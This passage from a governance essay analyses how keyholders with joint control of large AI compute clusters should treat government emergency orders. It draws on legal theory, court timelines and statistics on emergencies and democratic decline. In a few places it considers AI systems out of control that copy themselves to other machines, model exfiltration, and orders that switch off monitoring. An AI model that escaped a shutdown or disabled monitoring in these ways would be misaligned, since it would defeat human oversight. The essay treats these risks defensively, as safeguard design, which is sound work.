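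| Takeover of Prussia, 1932 | A partial ruling by the Staatsgerichtshof | 97 days | Federal control of the police |
| Hungarian decree ending court cases, 2026 | The Constitutional Court | 98 days | Three months' delay for the litigants |
| US tariffs under IEEPA, 2025 | The Supreme Court | 384 days | Nearly half of the refunds, at Troutman's count |
| US border emergency, 2019 | The next president | 705 days | Trump reinstated it in 2025 |
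| Canada's emergency and account freezes, 2022 | The Federal Court | 708 days | Appeals, though the government had ended the emergency after nine days |
| India's bar on detainees' petitions, 1976 | The Supreme Court, overruling ADM Jabalpur | 41 years | Nothing it could restore, since the detainees had been free since 1977 |

These cases are mostly famous disputes, so they may make courts look slower than they usually are. Diamond notes that in Oregon, a judge Trump had appointed found within days that the president's reasons for sending troops were "simply untethered to facts". But an order to unlock one of the country's largest AI clusters would probably become a famous dispute too, and the government would appeal.

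An early win in court may change very little. The steel companies won after 22 days and the tariff challengers after 116, but in both cases higher courts let the government carry on. Five of the eight court decisions in the table took more than three months. The Seoul assembly acted far more quickly, but its members had to get past soldiers to vote, and South Korea's constitution obliged the president to comply. The Reichstag voted almost as quickly but achieved much less.

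A keyholder's choice of argument could also affect the delay. The steel and tariff challengers won by showing that the president lacked legal authority, and neither ruling depended on whether the emergency was real. According to Diamond, American courts often treat whether an emergency exists as a political question that they should not answer. Some emergency powers require only a declaration, which leaves judges almost no legal standard to apply. A keyholder may therefore get a ruling in weeks or months if she argues that the DPA does not cover her signature, but she may never get one if she argues that the president invented the crisis.

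### How long would a cluster need?

Nobody has measured how long an unlocked cluster would need to do lasting harm, so any figure is a judgement. For example, a two-terabyte trained model would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If officials moved the copy to machines outside the keyholders' control, locking the original cluster again would not get the copy back.

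Training a new model takes longer. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at its full speed of roughly 10^20 operations a second would reach the 2023 reporting rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Large training runs usually get well under half of a chip's top speed, and at a more realistic 40 per cent, the run would take 29 days. At that rate, the cluster could have trained almost two such models in the 55 days of the steel case.

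A reasonable guess is that a government could do lasting harm, such as breaking into its opponents' computers, within hours or days if the cluster already held a capable model. If it had to train the model first, it might need several weeks. Both guesses could be too short, because officials would still need people to choose targets and act on the results. Using AI to replace large numbers of police officers or civil servants would surely take months, so a court might stop that in time. But if the shorter guess is right, only the first two corrections in the table came fast enough, and one of those failed.

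Signing an order now and suing later makes most sense for keyholders when the harm is to money or property. If the army takes a commercial customer's place in the queue for chips, the government can compensate the customer. An order to stop a cluster is also fairly easy to reverse, because the cluster can start again, unless a hospital or a power grid depended on it in the meantime. Other harms are permanent: no court can give back the months that Indian detainees spent in jail, and the Prussian ministers never regained control of their police. The harm is also permanent when someone steals secrets or copies a model, or when a government wins an election by spying on its rivals.

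A judge could reduce the danger without deciding the whole case, much as the Supreme Court did when it froze the steelworkers' pay. She could let officials guard the data centre but forbid them to run anything on it until she ruled. She would have to issue this order before five keyholders signed, which in the earlier example would give her little more than four hours.

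## Does a declared emergency show that a power grab is under way?

If no court can rule before 4 a.m., the seven keyholders must judge the order themselves. The declaration alone is weak evidence of a power grab. Many of the emergencies described so far did lasting damage, but most of those cases are famous because of the damage. Researchers who compared emergencies across many countries found that democracies are more likely to decline during one, though the increase is moderate and decline is fairly rare to begin with.

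### Most countries have declared one

At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's economic study *State of Emergency* (2024). In early May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency at once. Some of those governments abused their powers, but hardly anyone thinks all 99 were trying to seize control.

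About nine in ten constitutions provide for emergencies. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the same book, the share that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2017, while the share that required someone else's approval rose from 44 to 56 per cent. Hindenburg dissolved the legislature to save Brüning's decrees, and in 2017 only 15 per cent forbade doing so during an emergency.

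Rules like these affect how often governments declare emergencies, but perhaps not in the cases that should worry keyholders most. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments declare more emergencies over natural disasters where the rules make it easier, but found no such pattern for political turmoil. A leader who faces riots or a coup apparently has strong enough reasons to declare an emergency whatever the procedure. Where declaring an emergency is easy, then, a larger share of declarations probably concern natural disasters, so a declaration is even weaker evidence of a power grab.

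### Sixty democracies over four decades

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) ran what they describe as the first statistical test of whether emergencies and democratic decline go together. They studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. To measure decline, they used yearly country scores from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) in Gothenburg, which surveys thousands of experts on matters such as the fairness of elections and the freedom of the press and combines their answers into the scores.

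Lührmann and Rooney explained their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). V-Dem's data contained 54 cases over about 40 years in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They matched these data with records of declared emergencies from two other sources, and controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality. They found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one.

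A second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), raised the estimate to 75 per cent. Both editions covered the same number of countries and the same period, so the size of the effect seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers set up the analysis. The direction of the effect was the same in both.

They also found that when a substantial decline in democracy coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86 per cent of cases. This figure leaves out every emergency in which democracy did not substantially decline, so it does not mean that 86 per cent of emergencies end in collapse.

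Part of the link may also come from the way V-Dem measures democracy. Governments often restrict assembly and the press during an emergency, and V-Dem's scores count those freedoms. An expert might therefore mark a country down for the emergency itself, even if the government lifts the restrictions on time. Lührmann and Rooney reduce this problem by looking only at substantial declines, but they can't remove it.

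*Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?* used a different measure and found less to worry about in democracies. It covers emergencies between 1981 and 2008 in which governments formally notified other countries that they were suspending some treaty rights. Autocracies violated more rights during these emergencies, but democracies showed no statistically significant increase. Governments that file the required notice may be more law-abiding than most, which could explain some of the difference from Lührmann and Rooney's result.

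### Do emergencies cause the decline?

Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A leader who already intends to take power has good reason to declare an emergency, so the intention may come before the emergency. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* goes further and argues that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to invite the crises that let them use those powers.

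A crisis could also cause both the emergency and the decline in democracy. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil when the economy is in crisis, and an economic crisis can weaken a democracy even without emergency powers. Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss similarly argue in *Emergency and Escape* that governments suspend treaty rights in response to political uncertainty at home. Controlling for a country's level of development does not fully account for a sudden crisis.

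Someone drafting a constitution needs to know whether emergency powers cause power grabs, because if ambitious leaders declare emergencies but would have taken power anyway, tighter emergency rules would save few democracies. A keyholder wants to know whether governments that are seizing power declare emergencies more often than governments that are not. If ambitious leaders seek out emergencies, then governments seizing power do declare them more often. That makes a declaration better evidence of a leader's intentions, even though it weakens the case for blaming emergency powers.

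If emergencies mainly tempt leaders who had no earlier plan to seize power, an order on the first night would be less suspicious than the same order a year later, when the government has got used to its new powers. The available studies do not show how much of the link comes from each cause.

### Floods, riots and wars

Lührmann and Rooney's estimates combine emergencies declared over earthquakes with those declared over street protests. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* separates natural disasters from domestic man-made events, using consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies over man-made events were associated with a decline in democracy, but emergencies over natural disasters were not. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government, and that the likelihood of abuse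 depended on how the emergency provisions were designed.

Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024), in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, found a similar split in a sample of 170 countries between 1960 and 2019. Emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with lower democracy scores, while those declared over terrorist attacks showed no effect. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were associated with higher scores on most measures. They describe the results for conflict, protest and terrorism without printing the estimates, so the size of those effects is unclear.

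Their estimate for natural-disaster emergencies is surprisingly large. On a scale from 0 to 1, declaring an emergency over a disaster was associated with a democracy score 0.219 higher, while having a disaster at all was associated with a score only 0.013 higher. Declaring an emergency over a flood is unlikely to improve a country's democracy that much. More likely, governments that are becoming more democratic are also more inclined to handle disasters through a legal declaration. The sample also includes many autocracies, which have more room to improve. Peltz's more modest result is the better guide for a keyholder in an established democracy.

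An emergency order can be part of a power grab even when the emergency has a natural cause. Bjørnskov and Voigt describe how Rafael Trujillo, who became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, used a hurricane shortly afterwards as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law. He ruled for decades. Disasters can also harm democracy when no leader uses them as a pretext. IGCC's *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test* argues that repeated climate disasters can contribute to democratic decline in states that lack the capacity to respond, because a poor response damages the credibility of democracy and makes unrest more likely.

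One advantage of a hurricane as evidence is that everyone can see it and no government can cause it. Bjørnskov and Voigt point out that terrorism and domestic turmoil, by contrast, depend heavily on what governments do. A government can provoke a riot, exaggerate it or send in the police to make it worse. AI-assisted cyberattacks are even harder for an outsider to check, since the evidence may be secret and held only by the government.

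### What the pandemic added

So many governments declared emergencies over COVID-19 that a declaration alone hardly distinguished one from another. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues noted in *Pandemic backsliding* (2021) that scholars had not yet worked out which democratic standards should apply during an emergency. A separate V-Dem policy brief from 2020 assessed what governments did with their powers, using nine warning signs that included expanding executive power without an end date and without oversight. V-Dem then considered how severe the violations were and whether the country's democracy was already declining, and it rated 48 countries as high risk. A government could declare an emergency and still count as low risk if it kept to the standards.

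The pandemic also showed that governments can take exceptional measures without declaring an emergency. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset and Codebook* (2023) lists 14 of 47 jurisdictions with no emergency declaration. They include Sweden, Norway and the United Kingdom, as well as China, Cuba and Turkey. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments used states of emergency and executive decrees as substitutes for each other. A keyholder who became suspicious only after a formal declaration would therefore miss a government that reached the same result under ordinary law, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

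### Five democracies that declined

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), a study for the Israel Democracy Institute, examines South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. All five had been democracies for at least 15 consecutive years before their decline began. The study traces how leaders used formal emergency powers, similar powers under other names, and talk of emergencies to justify urgent measures. In Venezuela, for example, a law passed in 2000 gave President Hugo Chávez much of the legislature's power, which he used to issue 49 decrees.

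The two researchers picked countries whose democracies had declined, so their study could show how emergencies contribute to decline, but not how often they do. The Israel Democracy Institute acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies without breaking down. Its main warning is that emergency rule can make decline faster and deeper in countries where leaders are already dismantling democracy.

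The study is most useful for recognising methods. A keyholder who knows how Chávez or Erdoğan used emergency powers can look for the same steps in her own country, but she still needs to know how common those steps are when no power grab is under way.

### How much the label tells a keyholder

Suppose that a democracy has a 4 per cent chance of substantial erosion in any year without an emergency. This assumption is plausible. If all 60 countries had been democratic for all 43 years, 54 cases in 2,580 country-years would be a rate of about 2 per cent. Many were democratic for only part of the period, so the rate would be higher.

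A 75 per cent increase raises the chance of substantial erosion in a given year from 4 per cent to 7 per cent. The 2019 estimate of 59 per cent would raise it to 6.4 per cent. Even with the higher estimate, 93 of every 100 emergency years see no substantial erosion, and about four of the other seven would be expected to see it without an emergency.

If we also assume that democracies spend one year in five under some state of emergency, a thousand country-years would divide like this.

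| | Erosion | No erosion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency in force | 14 | 186 | 200 |
| No emergency | 32 | 768 | 800 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. It works with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. To update the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is when the claim is true divided by how common it is when the claim is false:

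odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the table, an emergency is in force in 14 of 46 years with erosion, or 30 per cent, and in 186 of 954 years without it, or 19.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6. Learning of an emergency would raise a keyholder's estimate of the chance of erosion from 4.6 per cent to 7 per cent. She should be slightly more worried, but she should not conclude that her government is probably seizing power.

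Her starting point may be much higher than 4.6 per cent, because averages over 60 democracies are a poor guide to a country already in trouble. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) concludes that American democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level and that legislative constraints on the president lost a third of their value in 2025. A keyholder who accepted that assessment might start at, say, 30 per cent. The same likelihood ratio would then raise her estimate to about 40 per cent. Most of her suspicion would come from what she already knew about the government rather than from the declaration.

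### Facts that would tell her more

Other details of an emergency could change the estimate more than the declaration itself does. The next table starts from 7 per cent and adds three facts in turn. For simplicity, it uses the chance of erosion in a given year as the chance that the order the keyholder has received serves a power grab. The likelihood ratios are all assumptions, chosen to illustrate the calculation.

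| What the keyholder learns | Assumed likelihood ratio | Chance of a power grab afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only that an emergency is in force | Included in the 7 per cent | 7% |
| The cause is domestic and man-made | 2 | 13% |
| The government keeps renewing the emergency after the crisis has eased | 2 | 23% |
| The order has no visible connection to the crisis | 5 | 60% |

Peltz's findings support the direction of the first adjustment, though not its exact size. If the cause were a natural disaster, a ratio of one half would lower the chance from 7 to just under 4 per cent.

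Renewal is harder to interpret because countries differ. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries take longer to return to normal when an emergency gives the executive more additional power, which suggests that some governments prolong emergencies to keep that power. But American presidents of both parties routinely renew old emergencies, so a renewal in the United States is weak evidence of any one president's intentions. Without the adjustment for renewal, the final figure in the table would be 43 per cent instead of 60. Breaking a constitutional time limit would be a clearer sign of a power grab than renewing within it.

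The connection between the order and the crisis deserves the most attention, because a keyholder can often check it herself. In Horváth's count, about 9 per cent of decrees in Hungary were unrelated to the crisis, which is a rough guide. If that is the share under a government that is abusing an emergency, and the share under an honest one is 1.8 per cent (a guess), then an unrelated order is 5 times as likely under the abusive government, which is the ratio in the table.

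An order that fits the crisis is not very reassuring. Under the same assumptions, 91 per cent of orders from the abusive government would fit, compared with 98.2 per cent from the honest one. Learning that an order fits would therefore lower a 7 per cent chance that the government is abusive only to about 6.5 per cent. A government that wanted to misuse an AI cluster during a real cyberattack could easily describe the job as cyber defence.

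An order unrelated to the emergency can also be harmless. Hungary's tax cut for sightseeing buses abused the procedure but was hardly a step towards dictatorship. An unrelated order to hand over one of the country's largest AI clusters would be more worrying, because the cluster could help a government stay in power.

The three facts also overlap, so the 60 per cent is probably too high even if each ratio is right. If governments renew emergencies over unrest more often than emergencies over floods, a keyholder who already knows the cause of an emergency learns less from its renewal, and multiplying both ratios in full overstates the probability of a power grab.

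### The number nobody has

No dataset measures the chance that a particular order serves a power grab. *EmPower Data* (Stewart, 2024) records declarations of emergency and martial law from 1995 to 2022 and, where possible, the places they covered. The *State of Emergency Mapping Database* (Zwitter, 2017) records more than 300 suspensions of human rights between 1995 and 2015, with their causes and duration. A keyholder could use these sources to compare emergencies, but not to compare individual orders.

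The Democratic Erosion Event Dataset comes closest to providing data on individual acts. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025) sorts events into types such as weakening the judiciary, weakening the legislature and manipulating the civil service. But a collection of suspected erosion events isn't enough to calculate the likelihood ratio a keyholder needs. The calculation would also require a sample of ordinary emergency orders, including those to clear snow or move medical supplies, and a way to judge the purpose of each.

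Horváth's review of Hungarian decrees came closer, though he judged whether the decrees were connected to the crisis, not whether they were meant to keep Fidesz in power. Similar work in a dozen countries would give keyholders better numbers than the assumptions used here. They would still learn little about orders to release AI compute, since no government is publicly known to have issued one to keyholders.

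## What is the case for obeying emergency orders, and what is the case against?

Past emergencies are a poor guide to whether a particular order is honest, so a keyholder also needs a view on how much obedience an emergency order deserves. Legal theorists have argued about this for a century. The six theories below concern presidents, judges, legislators and military officers. None was written for a private keyholder, so applying them to one is an inference.

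### Trusting the executive

Carl Schmitt, the lawyer who defended Papen's takeover of Prussia in court, gave the executive the most power. He opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." His best argument is that no constitution can foresee every danger, so somebody has to decide when the normal rules no longer work, and the rules cannot determine this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, modern liberal constitutions recognise no sovereign, and Schmitt argued against such attempts to do without one. The legal scholar Dyzenhaus explains in *The Constitution of Law* that Schmitt chose the executive because he thought courts and parliaments could not act decisively enough to perform the sovereign's main task, which was to tell the state's friends from its enemies.

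Even if somebody must decide, that doesn't mean the executive must decide alone. In 2024, South Korea's constitution let the legislature overrule the president's declaration of martial law.

In Schmitt's view, a keyholder would have no legal ground for refusing an order, because the law does not bind the sovereign in an emergency. But if the lock worked, the keyholders would share in deciding what the government could do during the emergency, which would make them partly sovereign. A follower of Schmitt would therefore treat them as rivals to the state. The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic wanting an "approval role" suggests that officials can reach the same view without Schmitt's theory.

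Dictatorship once had a narrower meaning. Schmitt (1926), in *Dictatorship*, noted that most writers from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century thought of it as an institution of the free Roman Republic, which gave one man sweeping powers in a crisis for at most six months. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter revived this idea in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He argued that democratic government suits peaceful conditions and often cannot cope with a great crisis, so it must then become stronger for a time, with the sole aim of ending the crisis and restoring normal government.

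His best evidence was recent. During the war the US government had rationed goods, suppressed seditious publications and sent the army to seize the retailer Montgomery Ward, and in 1948 the country was still a democracy. But his list also includes forcing tens of thousands of Japanese Americans on the west coast out of their homes, which shows that a democracy can survive an emergency and still do terrible things to some of its citizens. Congress did not compensate the people interned until 1988.

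Rossiter knew from his close study of Article 48 how emergency powers could go wrong, and he proposed eleven criteria for judging them. A keyholder could check at least three during the night: someone other than the person who gains the powers should declare the emergency, the government should specify how the emergency will end, and every use of the powers should have a basis in law. The message that the seven keyholders received at 11.40 p.m. fails all three.

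Dyzenhaus objects that Rossiter's limits do not really bind anyone. Several of them depend on what is necessary, and Rossiter lets the dictator judge that. Rossiter also excuses his favourite example, Abraham Lincoln, from the rule against appointing oneself, saying that Lincoln "had no alternative". Independent keyholders would partly answer this objection, because they would apply the criteria instead of the dictator. They would have more trouble with an emergency that never ends. In an introduction to the 2002 edition, the law professor William Quirk points out that most of the criteria assume a fairly quick return to normal, which nobody expected in the war on terrorism. An emergency declared over hacking would raise the same problem, because nobody can expect hacking to end.

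The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a more practical argument for trusting the executive. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they criticise the "strict" view, which would keep constitutional limits during an emergency, and contrast it with an "accommodation" view, which would relax them. Even under the strict view, they explain, judges may reach different results in an emergency while applying the same rules, because the government's interest in security weighs more. The practical disagreement is over how far judges should defer to the executive.

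Posner and Vermeule later argued that judges should uphold an emergency measure if the government has any rational basis for it. The executive has more information and expertise than a court and can act faster, and delay can kill people. They add that although the executive makes mistakes, there is little reason to expect judges to do better on average. Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, applies the argument to legislatures and "other government institutions" as well as courts. A regulator with a key would be one of these institutions, and a board of keyholders set up by statute might be too. A retired judge with a key is a private person, but she probably knows even less about the crisis than a serving judge would, so by the same reasoning she should sign.

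Posner's essay responds to Stephen Holmes, who argues that rules are most useful in a crisis and that an executive bound by them makes better choices. Pilots, for example, work through a checklist when an engine fails because people under pressure forget things. Holmes's argument is a good answer to the claim that rules only slow the government down. The Cato Institute argues that courts have often deferred too much to the president on whether an "invasion" has occurred, and it wants judges to review emergency claims in full.

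For a keyholder, the most serious weakness in the argument for deference is that it assumes an honest executive. A government inventing a crisis has the same information advantage as one facing a real crisis. Deference might produce better decisions on average and still fail in the rare case that keyholders exist to prevent.

### Making the executive answer to others

Dyzenhaus began with the judges of apartheid South Africa. In the 1960s the police held Albie Sachs, later a judge of the country's Constitutional Court, under a law that let them detain people for interrogation for up to 90 days. A lower court said that denying him anything to read would punish him, and that it would be surprising if the legislature had intended to punish an unconvicted prisoner. The highest court disagreed, because the law was meant to put psychological pressure on detainees until they talked. Dyzenhaus says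 the ruling encouraged the security forces to think they could torture detainees with impunity.

He concludes that to justify what it does in an emergency, a government needs a statute and must also respect the principles that protect people from arbitrary power. He calls a situation without law a "black hole", and one with the form of law but no real protection a "grey hole". He especially worries about grey holes because they let a government claim to be acting lawfully. His best argument is that a government that wants the legitimacy of ruling through law has to accept law's principles too.

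One objection is that judges have often failed to enforce those principles. Dyzenhaus describes their record in emergencies as "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous". He also cites political scientists who argue that powerful people obey the law only when it suits them. His reply is mainly about what judges and officials ought to do, which is little help to a keyholder who expects a police raid.

However, Dyzenhaus's idea of a grey hole reveals a danger in joint control itself. If keyholders cannot refuse, five signatures obtained by threats would make a seizure of the cluster look like an agreed decision. Dyzenhaus thinks judges who cannot uphold the law in an emergency should say so publicly. By the same reasoning, a keyholder who signs under threat should say that she was threatened, and perhaps she should sometimes refuse to sign.

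In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003), another law professor, assumes that officials will do whatever they think necessary in a grave crisis. He worries that if the law makes exceptions to allow this, they will remain after the crisis, so he would keep the rules strict. An official who believed she had to break one would do so openly, explain why and accept the risk of punishment. The public, or its representatives, would then decide whether to punish her or approve what she had done.

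One of his examples is Captain George Little, who obeyed a presidential order. During hostilities with France around 1800, Congress let the president order the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Little seized a Danish ship coming from a French port, and in 1804 the Supreme Court held him liable for damages because a president could not authorise what Congress had not. He had followed the president's instructions in good faith, but he had no assurance that anyone would cover his losses until Congress repaid him in 1807.

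The case supports a keyholder who wants to see the legal authority before she signs, although the Defense Production Act would now protect her for obeying an order issued under it. A private keyholder could apply Gross's reasoning in two ways. If she thought a lawful order was part of a power grab, she could refuse openly and accept the consequences. If she thought the crisis was real but the order had no legal basis, she could sign anyway and later ask the legislature to approve her decision.

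In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) replies to Gross that once officials publicly embrace lawlessness, they may escalate it by stirring up more panic and trying to make arbitrary rule permanent. Gross concedes that the US government almost always pays the damages when people successfully sue its officials for violating the constitution, which weakens the deterrent he relies on.

An order concerning an AI cluster raises another problem, because Gross's argument depends on a free public to judge the official afterwards. Voters can still punish a government that illegally spent money on weapons, but they may not be able to punish one that used an unlocked cluster to spy on its rivals and win the election.

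Ackerman relies on votes more than on judges. Under his plan the executive could act alone for a week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks at most if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. Opposition members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and could see all the government's documents immediately.

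The rising thresholds would help politicians who are afraid of looking weak. They could support the emergency at first, when it would pass anyway, and vote against it later. Hungary's experience suggests that the higher thresholds could block an extension. Its last extension won 69.4 per cent of the votes cast. With that support, Orbán's government would have narrowly lost at the 70 per cent stage, less than six months after declaring the emergency. But a party with two-thirds of the seats could amend Hungary's constitution, so the government might have abolished the rule first.

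Ackerman admits that creating a special emergency system could encourage officials to declare more emergencies. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) raise the more basic objection that he never settles which powers an emergency would give the executive. They also object that he would set aside much of ordinary constitutional law just when the lessons of past hard cases could be useful. Without a list of powers, a keyholder could not tell whether a declaration covered AI compute.

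The timing would be a problem even with a clear list. Ackerman's plan would probably favour obeying an order given on the first night, because the executive could still act alone then. He designed the plan mainly for detention after terrorist attacks, and he wants the state to compensate innocent detainees. But an unlocked cluster might do lasting harm well before the legislature first votes.

### Crises in which compute could save lives

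The practical case for obeying, which does not depend on any of these theories, is that a government may have a real emergency and need the machines. In late 2026, hackers used AI to attack infrastructure in several countries. During such an attack, defenders could use a large cluster to find flaws in thousands of programs, then write and test repairs. If the electricity is off in winter, a few hours' delay could kill people.

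The table gives rough judgements, not measurements, of what different crises might require.

| Crisis | Likely order | How soon it might matter | What refusal could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Unlock the cluster for defence | Hours | A longer blackout, with deaths in homes and hospitals |
| Fast-spreading epidemic | Unlock the cluster to screen possible drugs | Days or weeks | A later treatment |
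| AI system out of control on the cluster | Stop the cluster | Minutes or hours | More damage, or copies of the system on other machines |
| AI system that has already spread elsewhere | Stop other clusters, and perhaps unlock this one to help trace the copies | Hours | A wider spread |

Refusing an unlock order does less harm if the government can get the compute another way, such as by using its own machines or paying a cloud company to move other customers aside. The harm is the difference between having this cluster and having the next best one. That difference may be small in an epidemic and large in an attack that overwhelms every other defence. An epidemic also leaves time to ask questions, so a four-hour deadline for drug research would be odd.

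A simple formula shows how much depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the order serves a power grab, G the harm if the keyholders unlock the cluster for one, and H the harm if they refuse in a real emergency. Refusing does less expected harm when

p × G > (1 − p) × H

If p is 7 per cent, the earlier estimate for a year in which an emergency is the only warning sign, refusal makes sense only if G is more than about 13 times H. If p is 60 per cent, G only has to be more than two-thirds of H. The formula assumes that this keyholder's signature decides the outcome, and it leaves out the punishment she might face for refusing.

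Someone who thinks a successful power grab would be a hundred times worse than a long blackout should refuse even at 7 per cent, while someone who thinks the cluster would add little to the government's power should sign. Much of the disagreement about obedience comes from different estimates of G, and no country has yet had an AI-enabled coup on which to base an estimate.

### Why stop orders are different

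Published plans for an AI emergency often focus on stopping a system. Petrie's chip design is an off-switch, and the licences in the flexHEG proposals lapse unless someone renews them. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Neither measure depends on a declared emergency, but both would give a government much of what it needed if a model became dangerous.

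Suppose a government orders the keyholders to halt a training run because the model has started attacking other computers. Refusing would leave the dangerous model running, and it would not protect anybody from dictatorship, because the government cannot use a halted cluster to spy on voters or plan arrests. If the order turned out to be a mistake, the developer would lose some days of work, and the government could compensate it. The case for obeying this order is therefore much stronger than the case for obeying an order to unlock the cluster.

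The case for obeying a shutdown order is weaker when other people depend on the cluster. In 1975, the Indian government cut power to Delhi's newspapers, which helped it hide its arrests. A government could similarly shut down a cluster that journalists, courts or opposition parties were using. Without issuing any unlock orders, it could also halt every large cluster except its own and gain the exclusive access to advanced AI that Forethought warns about.

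An order's wording can also mislead. "Stop the current job and load ours" is an unlock order, and so is an instruction to switch off monitoring while the chips keep running. Keyholders can judge an order better by what would still be running after they complied, and who would control it, than by whether it contains the word "stop".

### Unelected keyholders and elected governments

Perhaps the best objection to keyholders is that they are undemocratic. In the earlier example, three unelected keyholders could overrule an elected government. One of the seven keyholders is a foreign institute that doesn't answer to the country's voters, and another represents parties that may have lost the last election. If hospitals lost power because three keyholders refused to help, voters could punish the government but could not dismiss the keyholders responsible.

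Supporters of joint control can reply that the keyholders' only power is to veto one dangerous use of one kind of machine. The government would keep its army, police, budget and ordinary computers. It could still evacuate a city, close a border or ask the legislature for new powers.

Democracies already accept vetoes of this kind. For example, an unelected judge can refuse the police a search warrant. Ackerman's plan goes further, since 21 legislators out of 100 could eventually end an emergency that the other 79 wanted to continue. Their veto would be easier to defend than one held by a retired judge or a foreign institute, because they would have been elected.

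The reply works only while the keyholders' veto covers a narrow use. If the armed forces, the tax office and the hospitals all came to depend on the same few clusters, three keyholders could bring much of the government to a halt. They could cause harm without bad motives, for example by misunderstanding a military threat that officials could not fully explain. A dishonest keyholder could also demand a contract or a change in policy in return for her signature.

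The strength of the democratic objection also depends on who created the veto. If a legislature set up the keyholders, it can change the law if they abuse their position, so voters keep some control. The objection is much harder to answer when a company picks its own keyholders and gives them a say over national defence, even if it chooses sensible people.

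## How should keyholder rules treat orders made under emergency powers?

Keyholders cannot work through these arguments for the first time at 11.40 p.m., so the statute or contract that appoints them should settle in advance how they respond to emergency orders. It could use one of four rules:

- Ordinary treatment: keyholders sign if the right official has made the order under a valid law, as they would at any other time.
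- Presumption of suspicion: keyholders refuse until the government has shown them certain facts.
- Blanket refusal: keyholders sign no unlock orders during an emergency.
- Limited release: keyholders may release part of the cluster for a stated purpose and a short time.

The best choice is probably to treat emergency orders as suspect by default, combined with a limited release. But any rule that treats emergency orders differently from ordinary ones has to define them, and the obvious definition works badly.

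### Which orders count as emergency orders?

Anyone can check whether a government has declared an emergency, but a rule based on that test would miss orders made under similar powers without a declaration. The Defense Production Act (DPA), for example, lets an American president compel companies without declaring an emergency. Hungary has similar powers in ordinary statutes, which Gárdos-Orosz and Burján call "quasi special legal orders", covering shortages of oil, gas and electricity, nuclear accidents, mass migration and health crises. In 2020 Norway's parliament chose not to trigger a state of emergency and instead passed a law that let the government depart from many other laws. The Norwegian example comes from *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (2020), by Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, who wrote it as members of the Venice Commission, which advises the Council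 of Europe on constitutional law.

A rule that penalised declarations could also discourage governments from making them. Democracy Reporting International's *Covid-19 and States of Emergency in Europe* argues that declaring a justified emergency is better than restricting rights without declaring one, because a declaration signals that special rules apply for a limited time. In the United States, the test would be too broad, because dozens of old national emergencies are still in force and every order would count as an emergency order.

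The rule could instead list the powers that trigger it, such as Title I of the DPA. A lawyer could check an order against the list in minutes. But a legislature can create a power that is not on the list, and officials can use a law that nobody expected, as the Pentagon did when it used procurement law against Anthropic. The list would also miss an oral order that cites no law, like the one that cut off Delhi's newspapers. And it would include routine orders, because the Pentagon uses the DPA in peacetime.

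A definition by effect avoids most of these problems. It asks what the order would do to the cluster and its safeguards. The Israel Democracy Institute took a similar approach in its study of five countries, which included powers "functionally equivalent to emergency powers" whatever the law called them. A clause for keyholders might read:

> An exceptional order is any government instruction, written or oral, that would release compute without the usual review, require a keyholder to approve a request, change the keyholders or their rules, or switch off monitoring. This definition applies whether or not the government has declared an emergency, and regardless of which law it cites.

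An ordinary purchase of computing time would not count as exceptional, and neither would a DPA order that moved the army ahead of other customers but left the keyholders free to decide. The drawback is that somebody has to judge what a vague order would do. A list of powers could help if the rule treated any order under a listed power as exceptional until five of the seven keyholders agreed that it was routine.

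### What international standards ask of governments

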